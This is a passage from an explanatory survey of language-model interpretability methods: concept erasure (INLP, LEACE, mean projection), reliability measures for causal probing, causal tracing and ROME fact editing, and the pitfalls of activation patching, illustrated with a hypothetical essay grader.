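INLP needs many rounds partly because its probes depend heavily on the examples near the boundary between two classes. Mean projection, from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, uses every example. For a yes/no property, it projects out the single direction between the average hidden states of the two classes. For a property with more than two labels, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used one direction per label, from the average hidden state of all other words to the average for words with that label.

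LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, also makes the class averages equal but changes the hidden states less. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with four points, which can stand for the hidden states of four essays. The first number in each hidden state is 1 for a long essay and −1 for a short one. The second number is the first plus 1 if the essay cites the reading, and the first minus 1 if it doesn't.

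| Essay | Before | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, cites the reading | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Long, no citation | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Short, cites the reading | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Short, no citation | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Essays with a citation average (0, 1) and those without average (0, −1), so mean projection sets the second number to zero. This also deletes the second number's information about length, which LEACE restores using the first number. Both methods remove every trace of the citation, but the average squared change is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE.

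The general formula is

r(**h**) = **h** − W⁺PW(**h** − **μ**)

where **μ** is the average of all the hidden states. The matrix W "whitens" the states, which means that it rescales them so that every direction varies equally and no two directions are correlated. P keeps only the directions in which the whitened states vary with the property, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts the result from the original state. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear edit that removes the property in this sense changes the hidden states less on average.

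They also prove that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average hidden state. A linear probe's average output for a class equals its output at the class average. With the usual (convex) loss functions, spreading the outputs around that average never lowers the expected loss, so the probe can't do better than if every essay's hidden state were at its class average. If the averages are equal, the probe would then give every essay the same output, which is a constant guess. If the averages differ, giving a small weight to the difference lowers the loss below that of a constant guess.

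This guarantee covers the probe's loss, not its accuracy, on the data used to fit LEACE. Suppose nine out of ten essays with citations score −1 along some direction and the tenth scores 9, while nine out of ten essays without citations score 1 and the tenth scores −9. Both averages are 0, but a cut at 0 classifies 90% of the essays correctly. Training would not normally produce that cut, because the outliers make its loss too high. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' tests, a new probe on the fine tags was right about 16% of the time after LEACE, slightly above the 13% from always guessing the most common tag.

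Making the class averages equal can leave all the nonlinear information intact. If essays with citations score −2 or 2 equally often and the others always score 0, the averages are equal, but a probe that squares the score can separate the classes perfectly. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear and might do something similar. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* used mean projection to remove gender from word vectors, but a nonlinear classifier could still identify gender with 81.6% accuracy, not much lower than after 35 rounds of INLP.

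*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) described removing nonlinear information as largely an open problem. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) made progress using a network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from an erased version and the missing label. On BERT's hidden states for short biographies, the method reduced a classifier's accuracy on gender to about 56%, close to chance, while another classifier could still predict the person's profession 74% of the time. With the best earlier method, profession could be predicted only 61% of the time at a similar level of erasure. The paper's proof that nothing about the property remains requires the erased version to be completely independent of that property, which training doesn't guarantee.

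### What the newer methods change about syntax

With the newer methods, removing syntax does much less damage, but the damage now exceeds the random control for all three properties. BERT still predicts 79% to 87% of words correctly after losing its dependency labels, compared with 7% in the original study. The gap between targeted and random removal is 14 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE for dependency labels, 28 and 23 for fine tags, and 7 and 4 for coarse tags. The pattern is the same when the target word is hidden. Removing the fine tags with mean projection lowers BERT's accuracy from 57% to 34%, while random removal lowers it by less than half a point.

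The evidence supports the view that BERT uses linear information about syntax, but the original experiments greatly exaggerated how much it depends on that information. As in the original study, the loss of accuracy was concentrated in short grammatical words. Mean projection lowered accuracy by 68 points on determiners such as "the", by 5 on nouns, and not at all on verbs.

The random control is also less demanding than it looks, because it seems to match the number of directions removed but not the size of the edit. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), which compares several erasure methods, notes the same limitation in its own random controls. After mean projection removed the dependency labels, the hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with the originals, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. After random removal, the similarity was 0.97.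 The larger edit alone could account for some of the extra damage, so a better control would also match the size of the edit.

When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back, its accuracy rose to about 97% after either of the newer methods. After INLP, it reached only 87% with dependency labels and 92% with the fine tags, which suggests that INLP had removed more than the property. But retraining the output layer may again explain much of the recovery, because after the newer methods, accuracy with that layer was at most 1.2% without the labels. The study also reports only single runs.

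The choice of removal method also affects where a property seems to matter. Belrose and colleagues used two methods, INLP and LEACE, to remove information about 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, had little effect before layer 8, and did the most damage at layer 11.

Later layers can restore a property after LEACE, as they did after INLP. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), a linear probe explained almost none of the variation in a property just after LEACE removed it, but 91% after the next attention block, nearly as much as without the removal.

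Belrose and colleagues removed information about part of speech from every layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing. They then measured how many bits the model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text; a higher number means worse predictions. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, scrubbing with LEACE raised the figure from 0.69 to 1.73, and an older method, SAL, raised it to 3.24. Random removal left it at 0.69. Both LEACE and SAL equalise the class averages, so much of the damage from SAL must come from losing other information.

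LEACE may have the same problem to a lesser degree. In the largest Pythia model tested, scrubbing raised the figure from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 achieved by predicting from word frequencies alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information would be unlikely to do worse than that baseline, so scrubbing probably disrupted other computations too.

### Properties that go together

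Dependency labels and parts of speech overlap heavily, because a word such as "the" nearly always plays the same role in a sentence. Removing one is likely to remove some of the other. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that removal methods that rely on probes have this basic flaw, because a probe also picks up properties correlated with its target.

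Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can give weight to a correlated property even when the target property alone classifies every example correctly. Their proof covers probes that leave the widest possible gap between the two classes. Logistic regression approaches the same solution when it trains long enough on separable data without a penalty on the weights. The size of the gap depends on the hardest examples, so if a correlated property such as length helps to separate those, giving it some weight widens the gap.

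Suppose the first number in an essay grader's hidden state records evidence and the second records length. The grader passes every essay whose second number is positive, so it doesn't use evidence. But longer essays are more likely to cite the reading, so a probe for evidence learns weights of (2, 1) instead of (2, 0). Two essays of the same length, one with a citation at (2, 0.5) and one without at (−2, 0.5), both pass. Projecting out the probe's direction changes both numbers, moving the essays to (0.2, −0.4) and (−0.6, 1.2). The essay with the citation now fails, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the grader had been using evidence.

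Kumar and colleagues tested whether INLP could remove a property without disturbing others, using classifiers that had no reason to use that property. They trained one classifier to decide whether one sentence contradicted another, on examples in which the presence of negation words such as "never" did not vary. They then used INLP to remove negation from its hidden states. When negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. In an artificial task, early rounds of INLP made the classifier depend more on the unwanted property, so stopping early could leave it more dependent than before.

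They conclude that amnesic probing would wrongly report that these classifiers used the property. This is a strong objection to relying on the drop in accuracy, but it leaves out amnesic probing's two controls. The random control would not help much, since random directions rarely remove as much information about length as a tilted probe does. The second control, giving the labels back, should help more, because a label for evidence can't fully replace lost information about length. If evidence and length are strongly correlated, though, the label could replace enough of that information to hide the problem.

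Mean projection and LEACE don't train a probe, but correlated properties affect them too. If essays with citations are longer on average, the difference between the average representations of essays with and without citations includes length. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a yes/no property correlated with a yes/no task. If the property's two classes have equal averages over the whole dataset, then either a linear classifier can no longer do the task, or a linear probe can still read the property among examples with the same task label.

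Their solution is to equalise the averages separately for each answer. On chest X-rays, this restored most of the performance that a linear classifier had lost after LEACE. A researcher could adapt the idea to essays by comparing those with and without citations within groups of similar length. This requires enough essays of both kinds in each group, and the researcher must already suspect that length matters.

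### Changing the value instead of removing it

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, reply that critics had tested only linear methods for removing a property. A counterfactual edit instead changes the property's value, for example from singular to plural. The Othello researchers made this kind of edit when they switched the colour of a disc. Canby and colleagues also say that the critics had asked whether a model could learn to use the property again after retraining. That doesn't apply to Kumar and colleagues' main tests of INLP, which kept the classifier frozen.

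To compare the two approaches, Canby and colleagues train separate validation probes and apply them to the hidden states before and after an edit. The probes' outputs give a score for intervention selectivity and one for *completeness*, which is how fully the edit changes its target:

completeness of a counterfactual edit = 1 − d(after, target)

completeness of a removal = 1 − k/(k − 1) × d(after, uniform)

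intervention selectivity = 1 − d(after, before)/m

Here d is the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities. For a yes/no property, it is simply the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". The target gives the new value a probability of 1, the uniform distribution gives all k values the same probability, and m is the largest change possible from the starting probabilities. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

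reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Suppose a researcher edits an essay's hidden state so that it no longer indicates a citation. The validation probe then gives "no citation" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Another probe's probability for "long essay" falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The largest possible change was 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2 × 0.9 × 0.75 / 1.65 = 0.82, and it is low when either score is low. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its reliability is close to zero if the property keeps its old value.

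Canby and colleagues tested six methods on subject-verb agreement in BERT, with sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the other property was the grammatical number of the noun just before the missing verb ("keys"). They edited the hidden state at the verb's position. The table gives the last-layer results for each method at its most reliable strength.

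| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Counterfactual, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removal, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

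AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but after removing their directions it pushes the hidden state to the other side of each probe's boundary. The three nonlinear methods adjust the hidden state by following the gradient of a nonlinear probe, within a set limit. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12. FGSM and PGD achieved the best balance overall, in layer 4. No method did well in every layer, and the two removal methods ranked last in nearly all layers.

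More reliable edits also tended to affect BERT's choice of verb more. Without an edit, BERT chose the right form 98.6% of the time. After AlterRep edits, it nearly always chose the wrong form at most of the strengths tested. This is expected if BERT uses the subject's number to choose the verb.

These results only partly answer Kumar and colleagues. The counterfactual methods did better because they were more complete, but they were less selective than INLP. Even AlterRep disturbed the number of the other noun, and the nonlinear methods disturbed it far more. A counterfactual edit therefore changes the target more reliably, but it can still change correlated properties.

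The measure may also understate how well removal works. A removal gets a perfect score only if the validation probe then gives singular and plural equal probabilities. But about 70% of the subjects were singular, and if the probe defaulted to this proportion, a perfect removal would have a completeness of only 0.60. INLP scored well below that, so this can't fully explain its low score. Canby and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the erased states are unlike anything the validation probes saw in training because every subject in an English sentence has a number. They did not test LEACE, but Belrose and colleagues found that RLACE's edits were very close to LEACE's, so LEACE might score similarly to RLACE.

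The experiment covers one small model and two properties with two values each. It also uses probes to evaluate edits made with other probes. The validation probes identified the subject's number correctly 99.4% of the time and the other noun's number 88.4% of the time, but this accuracy was measured on ordinary hidden states and may not hold for edited ones. The selectivity score covers only the other noun's number, so an edit could change the sentence's tense or meaning without affecting the score.

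Simai and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a newer, larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, when they used their method to make its text less toxic. A moderate edit reduced the average toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074, and the text's similarity to the prompt fell only from 0.387 to 0.352. An edit three times as strong reduced toxicity to 0.018, but similarity fell to 0.263 and the text became much less fluent.

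## How does causal tracing find the internal states behind an answer?

Causal tracing copies hidden states from one run of a model into another, trying every layer and token in turn, and measures how much each copy changes the output. Unlike all the removals and edits described so far, it doesn't start with a named property, such as grammatical number. Those methods also usually target a chosen layer and token, and a wrong choice can hide an effect, as it did when Lasri and colleagues erased number from the noun in a late layer.

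### Causal mediation

Statisticians use causal mediation analysis to separate the routes by which a treatment affects an outcome. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then has an indirect effect on the disease through the aspirin, which is called the mediator, and a direct effect through everything else. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated the neurons and attention heads of a language model as mediators between the prompt and the output. This analysis is easier with models than with patients because a researcher can run a model twice on the same sentence, but can't give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment.

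Their test case was gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model in their example gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" is about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities are 2.4% and 31.5%, and the ratio is 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To measure a neuron's indirect effect, the researcher leaves "nurse" in the prompt but sets the neuron to the value it has when the prompt says "man". If this raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28 (an invented figure), the indirect effect would be 0.28 / 0.14 − 1 = 1. To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes "nurse" to "man" in the prompt but holds the neuron at its "nurse" value.

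Across 2,873 prompts about professions, the average total effect was about 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias comes from training. To study attention, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and swapped "she" for "he". The sentence can continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". Changing ten of the small model's 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. The other 134 heads may still matter, because many of them reduce the effect and the search picked the heads that increased it most.

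The neurons with the largest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer. This result is less informative than it looks, because "nurse" and "man" enter the model through their embeddings, so copying enough of an embedding amounts to changing the word.

### Three runs of the same prompt

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, adapted mediation analysis to facts. They describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, being in a city, and Seattle. The prompt contains the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. Causal tracing then takes three kinds of run:

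1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings, which is usually enough to spoil the answer.
3. In the restored run, the subject is still noisy, but the researcher puts back the saved clean state for one token at one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there.

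If P stands for the probability of the correct object in each run, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Causal tracing inserts a clean state into a damaged run to test whether that state is enough to restore the answer. Vig and colleagues did the reverse, inserting a changed state into an otherwise ordinary run.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The subject has four tokens: "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". In the clean run, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923. Noise on the four subject tokens lowers this to 0.001, so the total effect is 0.922.

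Suppose, for illustration, that restoring the state at "le" in layer 6 raises the probability to 0.600. The indirect effect would be 0.600 − 0.001 = 0.599, or 65% of the total effect. If restoring the state at "city" in the same layer gave 0.003, its indirect effect would be 0.002. The prompt has nine tokens and the model has 28 layers, so there are 9 × 28 = 252 places to test. Researchers usually plot the results as a heat map with tokens along one side and layers along the other.

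A fragment like "le" can matter so much because, in a left-to-right model, its position is the first whose hidden state can draw on the whole name.

Meng and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten samples of noise for each prompt. If the noise is too weak, the clean and corrupted runs differ too little to measure anything. The type of noise and the choice of metric can also affect a trace.

### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

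The main experiment tested GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, on 1,000 facts that it completes correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the correct object from 27.0% to about 8.5%, and Meng and colleagues report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The table shows where restoring part of the computation raised the probability again.

| What they restored | Place | Average indirect effect (points) |
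|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs from ten layers | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs from ten layers | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs from ten layers | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 8.0 |

Restoring a single vector at the end of the subject's name therefore recovered nearly half of the probability lost to the noise. The exact size of the effect is a little uncertain, because an appendix gives the restored probability at this layer as 15.0%, which would make the effect 6.5 percentage points instead of 8.7.

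The figures for MLPs and attention come from separate experiments, so they are not shares of the 8.7. Those experiments restored ten neighbouring layers together because restoring the output of a single MLP or attention block usually had a negligible effect. A hidden state contains the sum of everything earlier layers added, which helps explain why restoring one state can have a larger effect than restoring one block's output.

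The strong effects at the end of the prompt, which Meng and colleagues call the late site, were unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from the last token's final vector. Restoring that vector therefore restores the answer completely. The new finding was the early site, in the middle layers at the last subject token.

Some facts did not fit the average pattern. In a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". In a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Electric" made little difference. In both cases, an earlier word already identifies the company.

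To find out what the MLPs contribute at the early site, Meng and colleagues restored a clean state as before but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted-run values. If the restored state no longer brings back the answer, it still requires processing by the MLPs; otherwise, it already contains the information required for the answer. States from the lowest layers lost their effect when the MLPs were frozen, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs.

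Freezing the attention blocks instead of the MLPs produced no such transition, which supports a particular role for the MLPs in the middle layers. If restoring a lower layer had less effect only because the restored state passes through more frozen blocks, freezing the attention blocks should have produced a similar transition.

### Where facts might be stored

Meng and colleagues used these results to propose the localized factual association hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, when the model reaches the last token of a subject's name, MLPs in the middle layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add stored information about it. Attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

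A trace changes activations, whereas this hypothesis is about weights. Meng and colleagues therefore tested it by changing the weights of one MLP, using a method called rank-one model editing (ROME). They treated the MLP's second matrix, W, as a memory that turns a key (a vector identifying the subject) into a value (a vector with information about it). To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they took the key **k** from the last subject token, searched for a value **v** that makes the model answer "Paris", and changed the matrix so that it turns **k** into **v**:

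new W = W + **Λ**(C⁻¹**k**)ᵀ

C summarises the keys that the matrix normally receives, and **Λ** is the error to be corrected, suitably scaled. For example, let W and C be the 2×2 identity matrix, **k** be (1, 0) and **v** be (3, 1). Then **Λ** is (2, 1), and the new matrix has rows (3, 0) and (1, 1). It maps (1, 0) to (3, 1) and still maps the unrelated key (0, 1) to itself.

On 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one essentially every time, and did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, it preferred the correct answer in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also taught the model the new facts, but it then preferred the correct answer for similar subjects in only 40.4% of cases. When Meng and colleagues applied ROME at different tokens and layers, it worked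 best at the last subject token, and edits in the middle layers generalised best to new wordings.

This agreement between average traces and average editing success is indirect evidence for the hypothesis. A successful edit shows that changing the weights here can control the answer, but the original fact might still be stored elsewhere. For individual facts, Hase and colleagues later found almost no relation between a layer's tracing effect and how well an edit there works.

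### Does the pattern hold in other models?

Traces of GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX looked similar to those of GPT-2 XL, although attention in the first layers had more effect at the last subject token. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that each model could complete. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token had the largest effect. Early attention was also important in Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, and in some of these it had more effect than the MLPs.

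The freezing test gave a different result. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, freezing the MLP layer with the most concentrated effect reduced the indirect effect by 84%, while freezing the corresponding attention layer reduced it by only 8%. Choe and colleagues suspected that information was bypassing the frozen attention, so they tried a stronger intervention. They set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions were still related to the subject. In Qwen, zeroing early attention caused a large drop in this count.

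They conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention layers. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that early attention gathers the parts of the name and the MLPs then recall the facts. Restoring attention would help because it gives the MLPs the clean name, and zeroing it would do harm because the name never reaches them. Freezing it after restoring a clean hidden state would do little, because that state already contains the name. Meng and colleagues suggested something similar for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, where attention has fewer layers to collect the subject's name. There were also exceptions within model families, such as LLaMA-3.2-3B, where zeroing early attention caused a clear drop.

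*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) also found the early site at the last subject token in Mamba, a non-transformer language model that has no attention. The MLPs in a comparable transformer have their effect only at the early site, but no component of Mamba does, so it is harder to say which of Mamba's weights hold the fact.

Mixture-of-experts models such as gpt-oss have alternative MLPs, called experts. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect of a whole block comes from one expert. For each model, they used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, and another 128 to test the choice. They measured the logit of the true answer minus that of a false one. They restored outputs at the last token of the prompt, so the results concern the late site.

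In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128 experts per token, restoring the block at layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90. Restoring only expert 69's contribution raised it by 0.46, or 51.4% as much. Substituting the same expert's contribution from an unrelated fact had almost no effect, so the benefit was specific to the fact. However, the true answer never became the model's top prediction.

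In Mixtral-8x7B, which uses two of eight experts, the selected expert did worse than the other active one. But the two active experts together beat randomly chosen pairs by 0.30. An effect traced to a block can therefore come mainly from one expert or from a combination, and the block-level result alone can't show which.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that start with a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, using context from both sides. They compared LLaDA with LLaMA-3-8B, and Dream with Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights were the starting point for Dream's training. All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs of the early to middle layers.

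The effect was weaker in the diffusion models, even for facts on which both models in a pair had about the same confidence. At its peak, restoration recovered 18% to 57% as much of the lost probability in LLaDA as in LLaMA, and 41% to 72% as much in Dream as in Qwen. Park and Jo infer that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and tokens. Part of the difference could instead come from the test, because diffusion models attend in both directions, which lets noise from later words return to the restored token.

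### More than one route to the answer

Later experiments still support the early site but make the storage hypothesis look too simple. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process a subject before the model can answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's hidden states directly from one selected layer to another. In the skipped layers, they inserted states from the same prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.

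In LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Most also had at least one alternative set of layers, usually longer and deeper in the network. Hochman and colleagues agree that the subject's state is usually ready by the early or middle layers, but their results don't fit the idea that each fact is stored in one MLP. The results also make any restoration experiment harder to interpret, because a state that is enough to restore an answer may belong to a backup route the model doesn't normally use.

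Some facts also change over time. For example, Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the year and copied the state at the last subject token from one run to the other. In all four models they tested, this raised the logit of the answer for the year the state came from and lowered the logit of the answer for the year in the prompt that received it. The logits of answers for other years changed little.

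The copied state contained more than a general signal for the year. When Niwa and colleagues estimated such a signal from other subjects and inserted that instead, it produced at most about a quarter of the effect. They also found that, from the middle layers onward, the last token of the prompt attends directly to the year, and that blocking this attention made the correct answer less likely. Patching only the subject's state would not have revealed this second route.

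### Places and properties

Causal tracing tests whether the state at a particular place in the network affects the answer. If restoring the state at "le" brings back "Seattle", something in that state matters for the answer. It might be the city, the fact that the subject is a famous tower, or just the complete name, which later layers look up. A probe tests for a property that the researcher chooses, so it could test whether the city is decodable from the same state.

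The two runs being compared determine how specific a trace can be. Adding noise to the whole name destroys all the information the model could use about the subject, so restoring a state may bring back any of that information. Changing only the year, as Niwa and colleagues did, limits the difference between the runs to information that depends on the year.

The same choice would matter for an essay grader. Suppose adding noise to the sentence where a student cites the reading lowers the score from 4.0 to 3.2, and restoring one state at the end of that sentence raises it to 3.8. The total effect is 0.8 and the indirect effect is 0.6, so this state matters for the score. But the noise also destroyed the quotation marks, the author's name and the grammar, and the score could have depended on any of these. A better comparison would replace the citation with an equally long and fluent sentence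 that doesn't mention the reading. This would require only the essay and a rewritten copy, whereas the probe for evidence required teachers to mark 2,000 essays.

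## How far can a causal tracing result be trusted?

### Noise, probability and windows

Replacing a student's citation with a matched sentence, instead of adding noise to it, can change a causal trace a great deal. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. It requires choosing how to corrupt the prompt, how to measure recovery and how many layers to restore at once. Meng and colleagues used noise, the probability of the right answer and, for the MLPs, windows of ten layers. Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied these choices in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* and found that all three of the options Meng and colleagues used tended to make the last subject token or the middle layers stand out more.

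One experiment on GPT-2 XL used 145 pairs of matched prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Each prompt was corrupted either with noise or by swapping in the other subject, and the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers were then restored at the last subject token. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while the swap produced hardly any peak. When the number of restored layers was varied, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with the swap.

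Part of the gap may reflect how much information each method removes, since the swap still leaves a landmark in the prompt. Zhang and Nanda also suspect that noise puts the model into states that did not occur in training, so its usual mechanisms break down.

Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Ann and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to". Earlier researchers had found attention heads, called name movers, that copy the right name ("Ann") to the end of the prompt. On ordinary prompts, the name movers give the right name 58% of their attention. Changing the second "Tom" to "Ann" makes them attend to "Tom", which is now the right name. Adding noise to the second "Tom" splits their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. The researchers then restored the heads that direct the name movers' attention. This restored all of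 the model's preference for the original answer after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. A researcher who used noise would therefore underrate those heads.

Noise doesn't always exaggerate a peak. On some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, the swap gave a sharper peak than noise did. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that results based on noise are wrong.

The measure of recovery matters as well. Instead of the probability of "Paris", a researcher can use the logit difference, here "Paris" minus "Rome". Suppose that these are the only two words in the vocabulary and that the effects of restoring different components add up:

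| Run | Logit difference | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 98.2% |
| Corrupted | −4 | 1.8% |
| Component A restored | −2 | 11.9% |
| Component B restored | −2 | 11.9% |
| A and B both restored | 0 | 50.0% |
| Component C restored | −6 | 0.2% |

Component C pushes against the right answer as strongly as A pushes for it. But restoring A raises the probability by 10.1 points, while restoring C lowers it by only 1.6, because the probability was already close to zero. Zhang and Nanda found a real case of this in the name task, where the right name had an average probability of only 3% after a swap, so no component could lower that average by more than three points. When they measured probability, they missed a head that earlier work had shown to hurt performance, but they found it when they measured the logit difference.

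Measuring by probability rather than logit difference also made the last subject token look more important. After a swap, the total MLP effect at that token was 4.33 times the total at the middle subject tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect by logit difference.

The table also shows why windows can mislead. Restoring A and B together raises the probability by 48.2 points, more than twice the sum of their separate effects. In GPT-2 XL, with noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, restoring windows of three, five and ten MLP layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed single-layer effects. The shape of the probability curve can't fully explain this, because the joint effect was typically at least 20% larger than the sum across both metrics.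 The layers may perform part of the computation jointly, or restoring them all may stop corrupted information from entering between them. Either way, a peak at layer 17 with a ten-layer window is evidence about the ten layers as a group, not layer 17 in particular.

Zhang and Nanda recommend using matched prompts wherever the tokens can be lined up, measuring logit difference instead of probability, and patching single layers before windows of layers. They also advise corrupting different tokens in turn. When they corrupted the repeated name, they missed most of the three name movers, but when they corrupted the other two names, they found all three with almost every method. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and patched only from the clean run into the corrupted one. By these standards, Meng and colleagues' evidence for a narrow band of MLP layers is weaker than it first appeared.

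### Does a trace show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues had supported their storage hypothesis by showing that edits worked best, on average, where traces were strongest. Hase and colleagues checked whether this also holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knows and, at each of several layers, compared the tracing effect with the success of a ROME edit, which changes one MLP's weights. They measured success by the rewrite score:

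rewrite score = (P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

An edit that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97 / 0.98 = 0.99.

Tracing results were a poor guide to where to edit a fact in GPT-J. Facts with stronger traces at layer 6, where ROME usually edits the model, were not easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative at that layer, at −0.13, and close to zero at most layers. Across all facts and layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

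These percentages need some care because ROME rarely fails. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at the last layer, so there is little variation left for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored rephrased prompts and similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL or a second dataset.

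They also tried editing tasks that should suit tracing better, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The clearest positive relation appeared when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task that closely resembles causal tracing. Even on this task, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance.

The study refutes the assumption that the layer with the strongest trace is the best one to edit. It also undermines the reverse argument, that a successful edit confirms where the fact was stored. The traces are still evidence about which hidden states carry information that can restore an answer. All layers write to the same residual stream, so a change at one layer can override what another layer contributes. A trace of the essay grader might therefore point to layer 12, while retraining layer 5 could change how the grader treats evidence just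 as well.

### What an edited fact leaves unchanged

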